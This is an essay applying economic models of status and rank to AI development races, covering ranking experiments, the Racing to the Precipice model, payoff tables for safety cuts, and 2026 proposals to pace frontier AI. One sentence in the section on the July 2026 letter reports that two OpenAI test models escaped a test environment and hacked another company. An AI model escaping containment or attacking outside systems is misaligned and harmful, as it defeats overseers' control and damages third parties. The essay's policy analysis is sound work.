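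The result depends on families becoming more equal. When returns to investment don't diminish, Ray and Robson find an equilibrium in which the rich stay ahead, everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, and nobody gambles. If AI replaced most workers, returns to capital might stop diminishing, and this version of the model would then describe the economy better.

There is also evidence against the idea that equality encourages gambling. People take more risks in more unequal countries, and Americans spent more on lotteries in states where inequality rose between 1980 and 1997. Ray and Robson mention a possible explanation from Ed Hopkins, that a wider gap between the rewards of high and low status can lead to more gambling, even though a wider spread of starting wealth has the opposite effect. Hopkins's distinction seems more relevant to AI than convergence between families does, because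 the first company to succeed may expect far greater rewards than the second.

### Experiments with rankings

Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014), in *Rank matters*, tested whether rankings change what people invest in. They ran 18 sessions with ten people each. Everyone began with 15,000 tokens and invested in 100 shares in each of twelve rounds. Dice decided the returns, and every type of share had an average return of zero:

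| Type of share | Usual result | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | Lose 15 tokens (5 in 6) | Win 75 (1 in 6) |
| Even bet | Lose 20 (1 in 2) | Win 20 (1 in 2) |
| Rare disaster | Win 15 (5 in 6) | Lose 75 (1 in 6) |

In one treatment, people earned money for their own tokens and heard nothing about the others. In another, they earned money the same way but also saw how they were doing compared with the rest. In a third, their pay depended entirely on their rank.

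People who were behind preferred gambles with a small chance of a large gain, and people who were ahead preferred gambles with a small chance of a large loss. Seeing their rank was enough to produce this pattern, which was almost identical when rank also affected their pay and disappeared when they had no information about others.

Leaders in the experiment chose gambles that usually protected a lead but occasionally wiped out a large part of it. Greater caution alone does not explain this choice, because the long shot and the rare disaster are equally risky by the usual measure, the standard deviation. An AI project that would probably succeed but carries a small chance of catastrophe has a similar pattern of outcomes, although behavior when 75 tokens are at stake is weak evidence of how anyone would treat a risk to everyone's life.

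Financial professionals seem to respond to rank more than students do. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 professionals and 432 students. Professionals who had fallen behind took more risk both when they saw a ranking and when their pay depended on it. Students took more risk only when their pay depended on rank. An earlier draft (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), with 204 professionals, reported that adding a financial incentive to a ranking didn't increase risk-taking further.

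*Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) compared 864 students with 330 professionals and found that publicly announcing the winners or losers had little effect on the professionals. Those who were behind already took more risk for their own satisfaction. These comparisons can't show whether finance attracts people who care about rank or teaches them to care.

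Fund managers behave similarly outside the laboratory. Dijk and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown and co-authors, in which managers who were behind halfway through the year raised the risk of their funds in the second half by more than managers who were ahead. But managers also have a financial reason to do this, because investors put a lot of money into the best performers and withdraw relatively little from poor ones.

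The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Linde and Sonnemans (2012), people were less likely to choose the risky option when another participant's high payoff put them behind than when the other's payoff was low. The experiment assigned these positions at random. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) find that the source of a ranking affects how much risk people take, which might explain part of the conflicting results. It also means that a ranking of AI companies may not affect risk-taking the way a ranking set by chance does.

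### Risks people take alone and risks they share

The bus driver's bet was attractive because nobody else's income changed with it. Suppose instead that a single coin toss raises or lowers every income in the town by 10 percent. The driver stays ahead of the same 20 percent of people either way. The driver now refuses, because no possible gain in rank offsets the small loss from income risk. Concern for rank makes people keener on a gamble only if it can change their position relative to others.

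Dijk and colleagues built the distinction between shared and private risks into their experiment. For half of the shares, one die decided the result for all ten people, and for the rest each person had their own die. They predicted that people who were behind would prefer their own die, since with a common die someone who trails the leader by 500 tokens and holds the same shares will still trail by 500. Leaders should prefer the common die for the same reason. Dijk and colleagues also cite a model by Roussanov (2010), in which the desire to get ahead makes people less averse to private risks than to shared ones. This could help explain why some business owners keep most of their wealth in their own company instead of spreading it across many.

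Shared risks become more complicated if people can stay out of them. Ray and Robson point out in a footnote that those who stay out have steady consumption, but their status still depends on how those who joined fare. They leave the consequences open.

In a simple example, people could end up taking a shared gamble that none of them wants. Suppose a single coin flip raises or cuts the consumption of everyone who joins by 50 percent, which lowers each person's log utility by 0.14 units on average. Suppose also that falling from the middle of the ranking to last place lowers utility by one unit and rising to first place adds nothing, which is roughly how the California employees reacted to news of their colleagues' pay. If nobody else joins, a person who does will come last half the time, so they stay out. But if everyone else joins, a person who stays out comes last whenever the others win.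 Staying out then loses them 0.5 units on average, compared with 0.14 for joining, so they join too.

Extinction differs from both kinds of gamble because it leaves no ranking. In the rank models, the worst outcome is last place, and the person in last place is still alive. On the scale used for the bus driver, a person who falls from the middle to the bottom loses half a unit. A person with Jones's value of life loses 6 units by dying, twelve times as much. A desperate wish to climb in rank therefore doesn't imply indifference to extinction.

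### One unit of status against everyone's life

AI development can combine a private prize with a shared risk. No published calculation seems to cover this combination, so the one here is new. Suppose that a developer's life is worth 6 units of utility, as in Jones's log case. If the developer builds an advanced AI and humanity survives, the developer gains one unit of status. To keep the status effect separate, suppose also that the AI makes nobody richer. The highest extinction risk, p, that the developer would accept satisfies

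(1 − p) × 7 = 6

so p is 1/7, or about 14 percent.

The developer's gain in status equals everyone else's total loss of status, so total utility doesn't rise even if the project succeeds. A planner who counted everyone equally would therefore accept no risk. With 8 billion people alive, a 1/7 risk of killing everyone means more than a billion expected deaths, and success would only change who is admired. Each other person's loss of status would be far too small to notice.

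The developer in this example has no taste for gambling. One unit is worth a seventh of what the developer would have after success, and the same person would accept the same odds in a gamble that killed only themselves. The theories of Robson and of Becker and colleagues add to this only when success is uncertain, for instance when a developer who is behind chooses a project that is unlikely to succeed over a safer one.

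The figure of 14 percent depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| The status gain is a tenth of a unit | 1.6% |
| Success brings the status only half the time | 7.7% |
| The developer values others' survival, in total, as much as their own | 7.7% |
| The developer counts others' loss of status in full | 0 |

The size of the status gain matters most. On the bus driver's scale, one unit is the distance from the bottom to the top. Few AI developers start near the bottom, and someone who moves from the 90th percentile to the top gains a tenth of a unit. However, developers may compare themselves mainly with other developers and care a great deal about coming first among them. An ordinary scale of rank may also not capture the value of a historic achievement.

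Both the developer and the planner would accept more risk if the AI had real benefits. If it also doubles everyone's consumption, with log utility and an α of 0.4, the shared gain is 0.42 units and a planner would accept a risk of about 6 percent. The developer, who gains 1.42 units, would accept 19 percent.

Robson's remedy of taxing the gain from moving up works only partly here. A tax on the profits of a successful project would reduce the prize, but governments can't tax fame. They also can't punish a developer after its AI kills everyone, so any charge for that risk would have to come before the outcome is known.

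### Founders, boards and states

The calculation fits founders best. They make the decision themselves, receive much of the credit and often have most of their wealth in one company. But a founder who goes ahead may simply believe that the risk is small. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent could accept it for a large general benefit without caring about status, so an observer can't infer the motive from the decision. Status and optimism could also reinforce each other if people find it easier to believe that a project is safe when it would make them famous.

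Directors on a company's board usually get less of the glory. A director who gained 0.2 units would accept a risk of about 3 percent, compared with the founder's 14 percent, so an independent board could restrain a founder even if its members also cared about status. A board that the founder controls would add little restraint. The experiments give some reason to doubt that even an independent board would restrain a founder. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry*, note that financial professionals usually invest for other people and that performance rankings are everywhere in their industry. Directors are in a similar position if they judge their company by its rank among its rivals.

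For the citizens of a state, concern for position changes the acceptable risk only a little. Suppose AI doubles consumption in one country and nowhere else, α is 0.45, and 30 percent of people's comparison is with foreigners. Citizens would accept an extinction risk of 7.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent if the whole world's consumption doubled. The difference is small because citizens mostly compare themselves with one another, and a national boom doesn't change who is ahead at home. Foreigners would face the same extinction risk without the boom, so they would refuse any risk.

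National leaders may gain more from their country's power than their citizens do, since their standing among other leaders can depend directly on it. States also have reasons other than pride to stay ahead. A country that falls far behind in military technology may lose its independence, an absolute loss to its people. Models of status would understate the risk that a government facing this threat might accept, and experiments in which professionals compete for tokens can't show how large that risk would be.

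## Competition for position and spending on safety

The developer in the last calculation gambled for status without considering rivals. When several developers compete for the same position, each has a reason to give up some safety to get ahead. If they all do so, their ranking stays the same and the danger to everyone increases.

### Hockey helmets and a payoff table

In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to explain this problem. Most professional players then went without helmets, though they knew about head injuries. A bareheaded player could see and hear slightly better, and didn't look timid. Many players still wanted a rule that made everyone wear a helmet, because then wearing one wouldn't put them at a disadvantage.

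Two AI developers, A and B, can face the same choice. This new example uses the units of the earlier log calculations, in which being alive is worth 6. Each developer that cuts its safety work adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If only one cuts, it finishes first and gains 1 unit of status, while the other loses 1. If both make the same choice, they tie and their status doesn't change. Each cell gives A's expected utility, then B's.

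| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 4.75, 6.65 |
| A cuts safety | 6.65, 4.75 | 5.4, 5.4 |

A and B each do better by cutting safety spending, whatever the other does. So both cut it, and they still tie. Each ends up with a payoff of 5.4 instead of 6, and everyone else on Earth also faces a 10 percent risk of death.

A developer gains by cutting safety only if being ahead is worth more than about 0.32 units. If it were worth only 0.1 units, both developers would stay careful. A contract that only one of them can win would produce the same table as a status prize, if winning it were worth as much and losing it hurt as much.

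### When status-seeking does no damage

Frank showed, for housing and safety, that comparison with others distorts people's choices only if they compare some things more than others. Growth economists have applied this to work and saving. Bill Dupor and Wen-Fang Liu showed in 2003 that people who mind what others consume can consume too much and take too little free time.

If working hours are fixed, comparison distorts saving only when α changes over time, which is also when the private and social discount rates differ. Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta derived this result, which Aronsson and colleagues treat as a special case of their model.

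If people also compare their wealth, someone who spends an extra dollar moves up in relative consumption and down in relative wealth. Aronsson and colleagues show that if the two concerns are equally strong, they cancel out and people save the right amount. If people care more about relative wealth, they save too much, and the remedy is a tax on capital income proportional to the difference between the two concerns. If they care more about relative consumption, they save too little, and the remedy is a subsidy.

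The case for intervention changes when people compare themselves with foreigners, because a national government counts only its own citizens' losses. Suppose the degree of positionality is 0.4 for consumption and 0.6 for wealth, and that compatriots make up three-quarters of the comparison for consumption and half for wealth. Each government then counts a loss of 0.3 for each and sees no reason to intervene. Worldwide, though, wealth is more positional than consumption, so all countries invest too much. Aronsson and colleagues find that governments that gave no weight to relative position would reach the global optimum without a treaty.

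Their model leaves out safety spending, which is where AI developers are most likely to invest too little. Anyone can read a new AI model's test scores on release day, but nobody sees the accidents that safety work prevented. If developers compete on capability and not on safety, they will spend too little on safety even if their total investment is about right.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less skilled team can catch up by taking more risk. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

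A team gets a utility of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The paper calls e enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity works much like α. It is the share of a successful AI's value that a team loses if another team builds it instead.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. Suppose one team then lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

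- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/n.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, which means that dropping all precautions gives a team enough of an advantage to offset the whole gap between the least and most capable teams.

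| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lowering enmity or making skill more important always reduces the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising μ, the importance of skill, from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 67 to 23 percent when all capabilities are public. If skill hardly matters, the teams take no precautions.

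More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

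We can calculate enmity, e, from the earlier estimates of status. If a developer's utility is 7 after winning, 5 after a rival wins and 0 after extinction, e is 2/7, or about 0.29. With five such teams, no information and μ = 1, the risk of extinction is 30 percent. If being ahead adds only a tenth of a unit of utility and being behind subtracts the same amount, e falls to 0.03, and all five teams choose complete safety. Status alone could therefore cause a dangerous race among people who care intensely about coming first, but probably not among people with an ordinary concern for rank.

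The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured e or μ for AI developers. The model also leaves out everyone who isn't on a team and doesn't allow the teams to agree to stop.

### What developers and governments said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

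Gao's colleague Shantanu Jain described incentives close to those in the payoff table. He wrote that each company and country has an interest in moving as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off with slower progress (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*).

OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the idea of pacing, in statements quoted by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter came about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Like the hockey players, people in the race were asking for a rule while still competing without one.

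Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". The essay proposes three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
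2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies to Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also supported him. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, replied that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it.

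President Trump rejected the idea a day after the essay appeared. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives that last claim some support, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But being more careful means giving up some of the lead, and a government that values the size of its lead for its own sake won't do that.

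### Why developers mind coming second

Hardly anyone in these exchanges gave rank as a reason for racing. Trump came closest when he said that the United States was leading "by a lot, every other country", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. Even that remark is compatible with other motives, and few people would admit to risking lives for prestige.

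Profit is enough to explain much of the race between companies, since a company that loses customers to a rival loses revenue whether or not its founders care about being admired. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors, and notes that Anthropic, which he considers the current leader, is preparing to go public.

Security can drive governments in the same way. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* quotes Amodei using the words "grave danger" and "militarily existential" about China. A government that believes this has an enmity close to 1 even if it does not want prestige. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) accepts that democracies need enough capability to deter attack, but asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. A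 country that wants security can try to answer those questions, while one that wants rank only needs to know that it has more capability than the others.

A developer may also believe that it is the safest possible winner. Amodei writes that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking that only he could build AI safely. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie.

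Developers who want neither money nor status can still race if each believes that the other's AI would be more dangerous than its own. A developer that thinks a rival's AI would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster would rather win with a 19 percent risk than let the rival win. If the rival believes the same about it, both can end up taking risks of nearly 20 percent, which makes each developer's belief about the other roughly correct.

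Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result. With two teams, μ = 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is still 33 percent as enmity approaches zero. A team that became more careful would lose to a less capable team that takes more risk. If enmity is exactly zero, complete safety is also a stable outcome, but each team would have to trust the other to choose safety.

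All of these motives raise e, so the speed of a race can't show which of them is driving it. But a planner should count them differently. When one developer rises in rank, another falls, and much of the profit a company gains by winning customers is profit its rivals lose. But a country that loses its independence is really worse off, and a safer winner would benefit everyone.

### Joint limits

An agreement to be careful would give each developer in the payoff table 6 instead of 5.4. Either could gain 0.65 by cheating, so the agreement needs inspection and a penalty. The penalty must exceed 0.65 if inspectors catch every cheat, and 1.3 if they catch half.

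Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the example, perfect inspection without penalties would change nothing, unless bad publicity was damaging enough to act as a penalty.

Critics also object that limits would protect the largest companies. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a rule Anthropic already follows would burden only its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that start-ups couldn't afford to comply and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit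 of a Trojan horse".

These are good reasons to let governments or independent bodies write the rules, but they don't show that limits wouldn't make AI safer. In the model, fewer teams usually mean less risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A cartel could therefore lower the risk of disaster and still overcharge its customers.

Agreement is harder when the competitors aren't level. A helmet rule leaves equal players equal, but a joint slowdown could lock in the current ranking. Suppose one developer is ahead, with a utility of 7, and the other is behind, with 5. If they keep racing, the risk of extinction is 10 percent and each has an even chance of finishing first, so each expects 5.4, counting extinction as zero. The leader would prefer to freeze the race and the follower would prefer to continue. The follower would accept a freeze only if it thought racing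 carried an extinction risk above one in six.

This may help explain China's response. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Amodei does write that pacing should not sacrifice the American lead, which gives a follower little reason to join. Falcucci suggests stressing what both sides stand to lose, as in Cold War arms talks. In the model, that would mean lowering e.

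If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, the support from Musk and Hassabis is some evidence against a pure contest for rank, because in such a contest the companies behind would be expected to object. But Musk and Hassabis gave up little by offering their support, since nobody had yet agreed to any limit on capabilities.

Some of the letter's signatories also had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful. He signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than a panicked one.

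Companies can also do a little for safety on their own. OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. That is more than the payoff table predicts, although a company near the front may lose very little from a short pause.

### Taxes on the prize

Frank's tax on positional goods would make winning less attractive by reducing what the winner's money can buy. In the payoff table, it would have to remove more than two-thirds of the advantage of being ahead for both developers to choose to be careful. It would not weaken the motives of national security or fame, and companies could move to countries without the tax.

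A tax on luxury spending doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones. A charge for skipping safety work, or a subsidy for doing it, would act directly on the choice that causes the danger. Like a joint limit, it would require a regulator who can measure safety.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose a much broader change in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that developing AI in an economy devoted to endless growth increases the danger, and recommend an economy that aims for enough rather than as much as possible, with caps on resource use. Caps could slow a race if governments enforced them everywhere. But people could still compete for rank in a smaller economy, and having enough wouldn't satisfy those who want to be ahead.

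### Competing to be safe

Contests for status can also do good, as the theory in *Polycentric status contests* predicts. Amodei hopes for a similar benefit from a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

In the payoff table, neither developer gains by cutting safety if a reputation for safety is worth more than about 0.68 units, compared with 1 unit for being first. Altman's promise the same day to match Anthropic's evaluators may be a small example of competition for such a reputation.

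Companies competing for a reputation will concentrate on the safety measures that people can see. Huang has accused AI companies of stressing security problems to sell security products. Outside evaluators could help by making less visible safety work easier to judge. Armstrong and colleagues warn about information on capabilities, so evaluators would do least harm if they published their safety findings and kept a company's technical progress private.

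### The risks of standing still

The remedies discussed so far are based on the idea that slower progress is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this is true only if the world is safe when technology stands still. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. Further development can lower the risk by producing technical solutions and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

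Suppose that existing technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year. Without progress, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years is 63 percent. If research would remove the danger after 200 years, the total risk falls to 18 percent. Doubling the speed of research would cut the time to 100 years. If that raised the yearly risk to 0.15 percent, the total would fall to 14 percent, but if it raised it to 0.25 percent, the total would rise to 22 percent. Faster progress is safer only if it raises the yearly risk by a smaller proportion than it raises the speed of research.

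Concern for relative consumption weakens the argument that people must get richer before they can afford safety. In the log case without comparison, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises the value of a life-year from 6 to 10, an increase of two-thirds. If α is 0.45 and the 6 is a private value, the social value rises from 10.9 to 14.9, an increase of just over a third. A society that counted comparison would already want to spend heavily on safety, and growth would raise its willingness to pay by a smaller proportion. This does not affect the argument from technical solutions.

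Richer people buy more safety only if someone can decide safety spending for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a planner who can, but developers in a race each choose for themselves. Greater wealth can increase the money available for precautions, but it can also raise the prize for winning.

Their argument is stronger against a permanent halt than against the slowdown Amodei proposes. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In the example, a two-year delay at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk from existing technology. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from advanced AI by more than that.
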